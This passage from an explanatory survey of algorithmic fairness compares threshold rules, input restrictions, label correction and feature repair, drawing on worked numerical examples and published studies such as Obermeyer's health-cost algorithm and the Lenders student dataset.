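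Effort, s, separates good candidates' scores from bad candidates' scores. In each group, bad candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 − γs, and good candidates' scores between γs and 1, so the two ranges are identical when there is no effort. The number γ measures how quickly effort separates them, and it is higher for the regular group (γ_r) than for the protected group (γ_p).

Suppose γ_r = 1, γ_p = 0.5 and s = 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6 for both groups, the firm accepts 67 percent of good regular candidates and no bad ones. In the protected group it accepts 50 percent of the good candidates and 25 percent of the bad. Equal opportunity requires the firm to accept good candidates at the same rate in both groups. If it does this by lowering the protected group's threshold to about 0.47, it accepts 67 percent of that group's good candidates and 42 percent of its bad ones.

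The change adds 17 percentage points to both rates. Fu and colleagues assume that accepting a whole group would lose money, so the extra bad candidates cost more than the extra good ones earn. Write α_p for what the firm would earn on the protected group's good candidates if it accepted them all, and β_p for what it would lose on all the bad ones. In the paper's main case, subtracting the firm's revenue under equal opportunity from its revenue with a common threshold gives

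(β_p − α_p) × γ_r s × [1/(1 − γ_r s) − 1/(1 − γ_p s)].

The equal opportunity requirement hurts the firm through extra acceptances, which increase with effort, from 3 percentage points at s = 0.2 to 17 at s = 0.4. Fu and colleagues liken the requirement to a tax on learning, and prove that the firm never puts more effort into prediction under it than under a common threshold.

The firm's profit falls, and it accepts a smaller share of the good regular candidates. The lower threshold helps good candidates in the protected group, but the poorer predictions hurt them. The next table gives an example using the paper's cost function, with costs set so that the firm would choose an effort of 1/3 with a common threshold.

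| Rule | Effort | Good regular candidates accepted | Good protected candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 0.33 | 50% | 40% |
| Equal opportunity, β_p 5% above α_p | 0.30 | 44% | 44% |
| Equal opportunity, β_p 20% above α_p | 0.23 | 29% | 29% |

In this example, the protected group loses once β_p exceeds α_p by more than about 8 percent. Risky markets, where mistakes cause large losses, are therefore where the requirement is most likely to harm the people it is meant to help. Even when the firm accepts more good protected candidates, they make up a smaller share of all the protected candidates it accepts.

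Fu and colleagues extend the result to any rule that lowers the protected group's threshold relative to the regular group's, which can include demographic parity. The result also holds in versions of the model with competing firms, groups of different sizes and equal default rates. Effort still falls in another version, where accepting more people from a group improves later predictions about that group.

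The result depends heavily on the gap between γ_r and γ_p. If effort improved accuracy equally quickly for both groups, the bracket in the formula would be zero and equal opportunity would cost the firm nothing. As evidence of a gap, Fu and colleagues report that a model trained on 3,776 loan applications was 73 percent accurate for men and 65 percent for women. That shows unequal accuracy at one level of effort, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how accuracy improves with spending. The result also requires β_p to exceed α_p, since otherwise accepting more of the protected group would cost the firm nothing.

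The disagreement with Hardt and colleagues comes mainly from another assumption, that the firm chooses one level of effort for both groups and can't spend money specifically on understanding the protected group. If it could, the same formula would support Hardt and colleagues' view. With s held fixed, raising γ_p towards γ_r shrinks the bracket, so such spending adds more revenue under equal opportunity than with a common threshold. Equal opportunity can therefore make general improvements less valuable to a firm but data about the protected group more valuable. Fu and colleagues themselves conclude that policy should aim to close the gap in learning. Neither paper measures what real lenders buy.

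### Accurate predictions with separate thresholds

An organisation can also leave the predictor alone and change only how it uses the predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness "should not change the choice of estimator". In their view, an organisation should predict as accurately as it can, using group membership if that helps, and then set different thresholds for different groups.

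Suppose a college wants 100 of its 500 places to go to a disadvantaged group. It gets the strongest class by admitting the 100 applicants from that group with the highest predicted performance. The same is true for 50 places or 150, so a college that cares about equity needs the same predictor as one that doesn't. Knowing applicants' race can improve the predictions when a test score means different things in different groups, as in the SAT example. In an empirical example from college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

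*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) points to another drawback of leaving race out. When ranking models were retrained on random resamples of the same data, removing race made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were unstable under every policy tested, with at most 9 percent of applicants consistently in the top 20 percent. A college that admits the highest-ranked members of each group may therefore be choosing them partly by chance.

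Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that setting a separate threshold for each group gives the most accurate decisions possible at any required level of demographic parity. A lender that starts from the most accurate decisions without a parity requirement loses the least accuracy in narrowing the gap in approval rates if it approves the refused people in group b who are most likely to repay and refuses the approved people in group a who are least likely to. This amounts to moving each group's threshold. Massaging picks people in much the same way, but changes their labels instead of the decisions about them.

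The alternative they criticise uses the sensitive attribute during training but withholds it from the finished model. They illustrate the problem with 2,000 invented job candidates. Past employers hired purely on work experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. Women also tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model was 96 percent accurate and hired women at 26 percent of the rate for men. A model trained for parity, but unable to use sex when making predictions, raised that ratio to 105 percent, while its accuracy fell to 74 percent. It favoured long hair, so it turned down some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

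An employer bound by such a rule would benefit from collecting data on hair length. Lipton and colleagues point out that these methods encourage people to add features that predict group membership, even if those features don't help predict the outcome. If the employer could set a separate threshold for each group, it would have no use for hair length and would do better to spend the money on learning who can do the job.

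The same problem arose with real records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme. Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's favourable labels to rejections. Parity training without gender as an input then changed the decisions for 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women. It raised the ratio of admission rates to at most 77.6 percent. Separate thresholds for women and men reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and almost 100 percent with a loss of accuracy of slightly less than 1 percent. The method they tested adds a constraint during training, but they put massaging in the same class because it also uses group membership to produce a model that doesn't take it as an input.

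Feature repair comes closer to separate thresholds. With a single credit score, ranking people within their groups and approving the top half of each group selects the same people as keeping the scores and setting each group's threshold so that half its members pass. With many features, repairing each one can lose information that a complete score would have kept. Separate thresholds also let the bank see how many extra defaults its policy is likely to cause.

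Separate thresholds, where the law allows them, still don't prevent careless selection. A lender can apply them to a model that predicts one group badly, and if that group is small, the lender may lose too little money to care.

Equal acceptance rates can also leave applicants with unequal reasons to become qualified. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, builds on an older economic model in which people decide whether to gain qualifications. If an employer expects few qualified people in group b and holds them to a higher standard, fewer will qualify, which confirms the expectation. This cycle can continue even if the employer must accept both groups at the same rate. Zhu proposes predicting each applicant's chance of being qualified as if they belonged to each group in turn, averaging the predictions with fixed weights, and applying one cut-off.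 A regulator could check this because it can inspect a model's predictions, unlike a human employer's beliefs.

### When a regulator controls only the inputs

A regulator often can't choose a firm's model or thresholds, but it can restrict the data the firm uses. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. The regulator wants few errors in both groups and a small gap between their error rates, which is a different goal from demographic parity. The firm cares only about accuracy, so it uses the permitted data to choose the algorithm with the lowest weighted total of the groups' errors.

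The regulator can ban an input, make it less precise or add random noise to it. For example, in 1997 administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, reported applicants' test scores to the law school's admissions committee only as ranges. Feature repair is another restriction of this kind.

Liang and colleagues prove that control of the inputs is often enough for a regulator to get the group error rates it wants. It can get the firm to produce any pair of rates that some algorithm could produce from the full data, provided the firm does at least as well as it would with no data. To do so, the regulator replaces each person's record with a recommendation to approve or refuse, which the firm follows because ignoring it would be no more accurate. The regulator is in effect running the algorithm itself, and it must know how the data relate to outcomes and how the firm weighs errors.

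A ban can be the best option for a regulator with more limited powers. In one of their examples, half of each group is qualified, and without a test the firm is wrong about half the people in each group. The test cuts that error rate to zero in the red group but only to 40 percent in the blue group. A regulator that cares only about equal error rates, and can't treat the groups' data differently, would ban the test.

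If the regulator can use group membership, it can do better than the ban by adding noise to the red group's results until they too are right 60 percent of the time. Both groups would then have an error rate of 40 percent instead of 50. More generally, when the regulator can adjust the data by group, releasing an input in some form is better than banning it if the input would change some decisions in both groups. This holds however the regulator weighs accuracy against equality, as long as each group's best algorithm is more useful to the firm than no data.

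Compared with releasing the full test, though, adding noise raises the red group's error rate from 0 to 40 percent without lowering the blue group's, which stays at 40 percent. A regulator that wants to minimise a weighted sum of each group's error rate and the gap between them benefits only if it gives the gap more weight than the red group's errors.

Hiding group membership can also be wasteful. Liang and colleagues call inputs **group-balanced** if each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. This can happen when a feature means different things in the two groups, as with the SAT scores. A firm that doesn't know people's groups has to compromise between the two algorithms. If each algorithm makes strictly fewer errors in its own group, every regulator in the model can do better by using group membership when preparing the data.

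Inputs are **group-skewed** if one group has a lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. Liang and colleagues found this in records of 48,784 hospital patients when predicting who would have more than six chronic illnesses the following year. The best algorithm for Black patients misclassified 4.2 percent of Black patients and 1.9 percent of White patients. The best algorithm for White patients misclassified 4.9 percent of Black patients and 1.8 percent of White patients.

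Here, controlling the inputs is not enough for a regulator that cares mainly about equal error rates. Few patients become high-risk, so a hospital that predicted none would be wrong about only 6 percent of Black patients and 2 percent of White patients. Equal error rates would require recommendations so poor that the hospital would be more accurate if it ignored them. In a second data set of 101,766 records of diabetes patients, the error rates for men and women were both about 39 percent, whichever group the algorithm was designed for. Accuracy and equality hardly conflicted there, so a regulator could have achieved its aim by controlling the inputs alone.

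## When the recorded labels are themselves wrong

When the recorded labels are wrong, rewarding a model for matching them rewards it for repeating the error. In the earlier arrest example, both groups reoffend at the same rate, but the police arrest twice as many people in one as in the other. Knowing someone's group therefore helps a model predict arrests but not reoffending, so training on arrests rewards the model for learning the group or reconstructing it from proxies.

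This is a serious objection to keeping the recorded labels, and Feldman and colleagues, who keep them, concede it. It is harder to decide what to train on instead.

### Predicting a different outcome

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th for the program.

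The programme is for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label is the next year's medical spending. It predicts spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are, even though the algorithm doesn't use race as an input.

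They then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. One label was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
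| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84 percent. (The paper also says that the Black share of automatically qualifying patients could rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until those at the cut-off are equally ill, not from changing the label.)

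Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score bands.

Black patients were 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those who qualified automatically, so demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have meant fewer Black patients in the programme. Massaging the labels or repairing the features to reach parity would have moved help away from the sicker group.

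Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the label column with a different measurement of each patient, the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Better medical data would still help a model predict that number more accurately. Rewriting selected cost figures would have produced a column that described neither what patients cost nor how ill they were. The argument about lost incentives therefore applies to rewriting values, but has little force against choosing a better-measured outcome.

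The new outcome also has errors, because doctors can record only the illnesses they find. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9 for White patients), so their records may still understate their illness. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which provide a partial check, also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

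Ordinary validation may not reveal a bad choice of label. As *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out, the cost algorithm would have passed, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Comparing several candidate labels is more informative and does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three outcomes using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available records, and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased outcome.

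### Reweighting towards an unseen true label

Often nobody has recorded a better outcome. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) try to recover the true labels from the biased ones. They assume that the true labels meet the chosen fairness condition, such as demographic parity, and that a decision-maker who was trying to be accurate distorted them. They also assume that the recorded labels are the closest to the true ones of any labels with the same amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities.

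For demographic parity, this implies that the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a favourable label by a factor k that is the same throughout a group:

odds(Y = 1 | x) = k × odds(Y* = 1 | x).

Suppose k is 1/3 in the disadvantaged group. Someone with a 90 percent chance of deserving a favourable label has odds of 9 to 1. The bias cuts these odds to 3 to 1, so the person's chance of receiving a favourable label is 75 percent. For someone with a 50 percent chance of deserving one, the chance of receiving it falls to 25 percent.

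Weights can undo this without changing any label. For example, each favourable record in the group can get a weight of 3/4 and each unfavourable one a weight of 1/4. Among 100 people like the first person, the 75 favourable records then have a total weight of 56.25 and the 25 unfavourable ones a total of 6.25. The score that minimises the weighted squared loss is 56.25/62.5 = 0.9, the true chance. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumptions hold, training on the reweighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others. A sufficiently flexible model can still fit everyone well.

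In practice nobody knows k, so the algorithm searches for the weights:

1. Give every record the same weight and train a model.
2. Compare each group's rate of favourable predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise a group's coefficient, λ, if its rate is too low, and lower it if the rate is too high.
4. Give the group's favourable records a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its unfavourable records a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ).
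5. Train the model again, then repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The algorithm estimates the bias indirectly, by treating the whole gap between the groups' predictions as bias. This assumes that correct labels would produce no gap.

Jiang and Nachum tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where they knew the true labels. They relabeled a random 20 percent of the training images as "2". A model trained on the corrupted labels classified 88.2 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.9 percent for one trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised accuracy to 96.2 percent. But they gave the method the correct target, that 10 percent of images should be 2s. An employer has no comparable figure for how many applicants in each group were qualified.

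On real data, errors could be measured only against the recorded labels. For demographic parity on the census data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between groups and raised the error rate from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. On data about US communities, where the task was to predict which had crime rates above the 70th percentile, the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 percent, about the same as if the model had predicted that no community had a high crime rate. The reweighted model is close to useless if the recorded crime rates are roughly right, but if they are as biased as the method assumes, the error rate is a poor measure of how good the model is.

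### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

Another option is to leave the data as recorded and limit which rules training may choose. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when this leads back to the rule that best predicts the true outcome. They assume that:

- The best rule approves the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in both, so the groups have equal rates of favourable true outcomes.
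- Within each group, the best rule is equally likely to be wrong about anyone.
- Bias affects only the disadvantaged group, b. Some of its records may be missing, and some people with favourable true outcomes have unfavourable labels. Which of them this happens to is random.
- The labels are not too noisy, and group a is large enough.

When the only bias is mislabelling, the last condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

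where r is group b's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of group b's favourable labels that the bias has changed. If group b is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, the condition holds for any ν below 1.

Suppose 300 people from group a and 100 from group b apply for jobs. The best rule accepts half of each group and is right 90 percent of the time. In group b, 45 of the 50 people it accepts are qualified, as are 5 of the 50 it rejects. A biased manager has recorded 60 percent of group b's qualified people as unqualified, so only 18 of the 45 and 2 of the 5 are labelled qualified. Rejecting all of group b contradicts 20 recorded labels, while the best rule contradicts 34, so ordinary training rejects everyone in the group. This is wrong about the 50 people who are actually qualified, whereas the best rule is wrong about 10 people.

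Equal opportunity, measured on the recorded labels, prevents this. A rule that rejects all of group b would also have to reject all of group a, which would add 120 errors in group a. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts 90 percent of the people recorded as qualified in each group, 135 of 150 in group a and 18 of 20 in group b. The manager's errors were random, so they reduced the number of people recorded as qualified but not the share of them that the rule accepts. The best rule also makes the fewest errors on the biased labels of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity.

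Equalised odds would rule out the best rule because, among people recorded as unqualified, that rule accepts 15 of 150 in group a (10 percent) but 32 of 80 in group b (40 percent). The rate is higher in group b because many of those 32 are in fact qualified. Equalised odds can therefore forbid the most accurate rule when the labels are wrong, even though it rewards accuracy when they are right.

Blum and Stangl also say that demographic parity fails under each kind of bias. It fails when records are missing, because a rule that accepts equal shares of the real groups may accept unequal shares of the people in the file. But the claim seems too strong for mislabelling alone. Changing labels doesn't change who is in the file, so the best rule in the example still accepts half of each group, and no other rule that meets parity makes fewer errors against the recorded labels.

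Reweighting works for either missing records or mislabelling, but can fail when both occur. Suppose 60 of the 240 people in group b are qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified people's records are missing, which leaves 60, and half of the qualified people are wrongly given unfavourable labels. Group b then has 120 recorded people, and 30 of them, or a quarter, have favourable labels. If a quarter of group a also has favourable labels, there is no gap between the groups, so neither reweighting nor massaging changes anything. But because half of the qualified people in group b have unfavourable labels, accepting only the qualified people produces as many errors on the training data as rejecting the whole group. Equal opportunity still leads to the best rule if group a is large enough.

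These results assume unlimited data and a simple kind of bias. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends them to any distribution of data, provided the most accurate rule is fair and robust. If the groups really differ in ways that make the most accurate rule unfair, the fairness constraint will exclude that rule.

### Scoring against unbiased labels

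In most experiments, fairer models are less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that this can result from how the models are scored. Researchers often suspect bias in the labels when they design a method, then score it as though those labels were correct.

Real data rarely include unbiased labels, so Wick and colleagues simulated them. One of their data sets was based on the Compas records of defendants. They generated an unbiased label for each person, then a biased version of it, and trained models that enforced parity to different degrees. The fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

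Their own training method keeps the recorded labels and adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They calculate the penalty on extra unlabelled records, which can be more representative than the labelled ones. In their simulations, this helped to overcome bias both in who had labels and in the labels themselves.

Wick and colleagues built equality between the groups into their simulation by making the unbiased labels independent of group membership. They admit that this can look like begging the question, but reply, correctly, that a fair model need not be accurate, since random guessing also satisfies parity. Their result still depends on the groups being equal, and they accept that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy when the groups differ. In artificial data with several kinds of bias, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found that existing fairness methods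 generally achieved fairness but had limited accuracy even on the unbiased data.

### When an extra feature makes the predictions worse

Label bias also affects which features a model should use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a stand-in for the true outcome. This is an exception to the usual advice, which is to include everything because a model can learn to ignore what doesn't help.

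They use the example of predicting crime from arrests. The following numbers illustrate their reasoning. In each of two neighbourhoods, half the people have an 80 percent chance of offending in any year and half have a 20 percent chance. The police arrest 60 percent of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30 percent in the second. Now consider the people who were not arrested last year:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
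|---|---|---|
| Will offend this year | 42% | 47% |
| Police will arrest this year | 25% | 14% |

Avoiding arrest is stronger evidence of good behaviour where there are more police, so people who have avoided arrest are less likely to offend in the heavily policed neighbourhood than in the lightly policed one. They are still more likely to be arrested there. A model that uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore predict arrests better, but it will wrongly rank people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as more likely to offend.

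Let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding Z changes the expected squared error in predicting Y* by at least

−2 × E[Cov(E[Y | X, Z], Y* | X)].

Adding Z makes the model worse if, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions tend to have lower true outcomes, because the covariance is then negative. In simple cases, this happens when Z is positively related to the recorded label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. If the recorded label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra features still generally help.

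They tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who really went on to offend, and the arrest data can't show how offending relates to the area, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about that relationship. The model without the area was better when people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The model with the area was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

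The health data allow a direct test because they include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using artificial records built to resemble the ones Obermeyer and colleagues studied. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every size of programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

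So removing features can reduce the harm from a biased label without changing the label. Adding the sensitive attribute helped in the earlier examples, but it doesn't always help. Knowing a student's sex corrected for a biased music test because the label, the student's final result, was fair. When the label is biased, the same information can help the model learn the bias.

### What a correction has to assume

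No one can tell from the recorded labels alone how biased they are. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group a and 30 of 100 in group b have favourable labels. A prejudiced manager may have wrongly rejected 20 people in group b, or every label may be right. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish them without further information. Changing 20 unfavourable labels in group b to favourable ones would correct the data in the first case if it picked the right people, but would create 20 errors in the second.

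Such errors can lose a lender money. The cautious lender from earlier loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it applies the weights from the example of Jiang and Nachum's method, people in group b whose records show a 75 percent repayment rate now score 0.9, so the lender approves them. If the records were in fact right, three of every four such borrowers repay and one defaults, so the lender earns three units and loses four.

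To justify a correction, an organisation needs evidence of which group's labels are wrong, in which direction and how often, and whether records are missing as well. It also needs to know how the errors are spread within the group. If one prejudiced branch manager caused them all, a correction applied to the whole group does too little for the group's applicants at that branch and too much for those at other branches. Blum and Stangl warn that the form of a reweighting correction depends on the exact model of the bias.

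Recent work has not removed this requirement. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) states that existing tools apply only when true labels are available or the bias is known, and proposes a way to detect label bias in images without knowing its form. *GFLC* (2025), which presents a method for correcting labels, cites Wang, Liu and Levy's finding that label errors can make some fairness methods more biased than ordinary training.

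Leaving the labels alone assumes that they are accurate enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that flipping some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few of the group's records did. Even a weak label bias had a sizeable effect.

Evidence about the size of the bias can come from outside the recorded data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and compared it with where police issued tickets.

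When outside evidence gives only a rough idea of how biased the labels are, a designer can test how much a wrong guess matters. *ProbLog4Fairness* does this with artificial data by fixing the real rate of label bias at 0.3, varying the rate that the correction assumes, and scoring the results against unbiased labels. An organisation could also measure the true outcome for a small sample of people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that even a sample too small to train a model can help show which features to use. An employer could, for example, have independent assessors re-examine a few hundred past applications without seeing the original decisions, then score each proposed correction against their judgements.

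## Experiments that compare the two kinds of edit

Researchers rarely have a second, more reliable set of labels, so they usually score fairness methods against the recorded labels. These scores can't show whether a method corrects discrimination or adds errors. A few newer experiments use data with both a biased label and a cleaner one.

### Comparisons on recorded labels

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) made an early broad comparison in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They tested feature repair, three methods that change the learning algorithm, and several ordinary models, but no method that edits training labels. Their five data sets were the census data, German credit, the firefighters' exam and two versions of the Compas records.

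Friedler and colleagues divided each data set at random ten times, training on two thirds of the records and testing on the rest. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set, and the same method could give very different results from one division to the next. On the census data, one method that constrains training gave perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its fairness varied so much that they thought it might be a less desirable choice.

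Small test sets explain some of this. The firefighter test set was a third of 118 people, or 39, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but the census test sets had about 10,000 people each. Careless evaluation may also contribute. *FairPrep* (2019), which reused some of the same data sets, models and methods, reports that standard evaluation practice and data cleaning can change how effective a fairness method is.

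The results of feature repair also depended on how the researchers defined the groups. With one type of model, the support vector machine, predictions were more accurate when they merged all non-white people into a single group. They suspect that ranking people within their group preserves more information when the group is large.

Later comparisons expanded the range of methods more than the range of data. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a 2023 comparison covered seventeen methods but used only the five data sets that came with a popular software toolkit, including the census, Compas and German credit data.

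### Scoring the edited table

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a different tool, also called FairPrep, for comparing methods that edit data. The researchers applied four methods and examined the labels in the edited data before training any model. This table gives the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable labels, with the number of favourable labels in brackets.

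| Method | Census | Compas | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 (11,687) | 0.79 (2,795) | 0.90 (700) |
| Reweighting | 1.00 (11,687) | 1.00 (2,795) | 1.00 (700) |
| Feature repair | 0.36 (11,687) | 0.79 (2,795) | 0.90 (700) |
| Learned representations | 0.60 (4,664) | 0.79 (161) | 1.00 (1,000) |
| Calmon and colleagues' method | 0.82 (12,330) | 0.91 (2,793) | 0.93 (694) |

Reweighting reaches 1.00 by design. It gives each record the weight

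P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y),

which is the share of such records there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the earlier example of 200 borrowers, 62 of the 100 people in group a repaid and 48 of the 100 in group b. Each repayer in group a would get a weight of 0.89 and each repayer in group b a weight of 1.15, so both groups would have a weighted total of 55 repayers.

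Feature repair can't change these ratios, because it doesn't change any labels. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that repair does little by itself to correct disparities, but their measure could not have detected an improvement. Repair is meant to change a model's predictions, and it did so in the experiments of Del Barrio and colleagues.

On the German data, the learned representations method got a perfect fairness score by giving all 1,000 applicants a favourable label. The original method of Zemel and colleagues keeps the recorded labels, but this version evidently replaces them. Real software thus produced the same outcome as the example of the bank that labels everyone a repayer. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such data may be unusable. A fairness score calculated on labels that the method edited is very weak evidence about the method.

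They give results from a trained model only for reweighting on the census data. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original model, and the gap between groups in favourable predictions was smaller at most thresholds.

### A larger test of predictions

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares the predictions of trained models. One task was to predict which of 1,138,289 people in US census survey data had public health insurance. The label-editing method, Label Flipping, comes from research on correcting mislabelled images and differs from massaging. The resampling method changes how many records of each kind are in the training data.

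Unfairness here is the largest percentage difference between any group's rate of favourable predictions and the overall rate. The table gives the best accuracy on the recorded labels within each of three limits on unfairness. Combined groups are defined by sex, age and race together.

| Method | Two groups, limit 10% | Combined groups, limit 100% | Combined groups, limit 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature repair | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
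| Label Flipping | 78.8% | 78.8% | not reached |
| Resampling | 78.8% | 78.7% | not reached |
| Separate thresholds | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

A model with no fairness method was 78.8 percent accurate. Label Flipping lost almost no accuracy but could not meet the strictest fairness limit. Feature repair met it but lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Separate thresholds met it with no loss of accuracy, as expected from the proof by Lipton and colleagues. Defrance and colleagues think the labels in these data are free of label bias, so the test favours methods that don't change them.

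### Students with two labels

Researchers can test whether a method recovers the true outcome only if their data record that outcome separately. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes such a data set, which Lenders built with Toon Calders and first published in 2023. It covers 856 secondary school students and includes whether each one passed a final exam, which serves as the clean label.

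The biased label comes from people who read short profiles of eight students, with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the students and predicted their grades without seeing their exam papers. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a preliminary study, participants gave some profiles lower grades when the student had a boy's name instead of a girl's.

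Lenders turned the rankings into labels by marking the bottom two students in each set of eight as failing and the top two as passing. The other four kept their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Really passed | 361 (84%) | 346 (81%) |
| Biased label is a pass | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed, but biased label is a fail | 54 | 105 |
| Failed, but biased label is a pass | 17 | 7 |

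The bias widened the gap between girls and boys from 3.5 percentage points to 17.8. Lenders then trained models on the biased labels using four fairness methods. Massaging and the comparison with neighbours edit labels, while the other two change the learning algorithm.

Massaging looked effective when scored on the biased labels, because it narrowed the gap without losing much accuracy. On the real exam results, it still narrowed the gap but predicted who passed less accurately than a model with no correction. Lenders calls this "window dressing". The method that uses comparison with neighbours did better, particularly with logistic regression.

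The counts in the table may explain why massaging did badly. Closing the gap in the whole file takes 38 pairs of flips, by the formula given earlier. Massaging would therefore mark 38 girls as failing, but only 17 girls had wrongly been marked as passing, so at least 21 of these changes would be new errors. It would also correct the labels of at most 38 of the 105 boys wrongly marked as failing. The participants' bias had cut the total number of favourable labels from 707 to 572, and massaging keeps that total fixed, whereas comparing neighbours can restore passes without taking any away.

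Massaging would probably also relabel the wrong boys. It changes labels from fail to pass, starting with the highest-ranked boys. Of the 105 boys who passed but were marked as failing, 66 studied for less than two hours. Participants counted short study times against students, so a ranker trained on their labels would tend to put these 66 near the bottom.

Much of the bias depended on study time rather than sex alone. Among students who studied for less than two hours, 36 percent of the boys and 32 percent of the girls had passed but were marked as failing, so a correction based only on sex would miss these girls. There were twice as many boys as girls in this category, which helps to explain the overall gap.

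### How the rankings change

Defrance and colleagues used the same students to test a wider range of methods, including feature repair and Label Flipping. They trained on the biased labels and averaged the results over five random divisions of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the real exam results. The methods with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse than the others on the real results.

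This reversal is a strong reason not to choose a method by its accuracy on suspect labels. It doesn't show that editing features generally works better than editing labels, or the reverse. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better predictions either, as the massaging results on the same students show, because accuracy improves only if the method changes predictions that were wrong.

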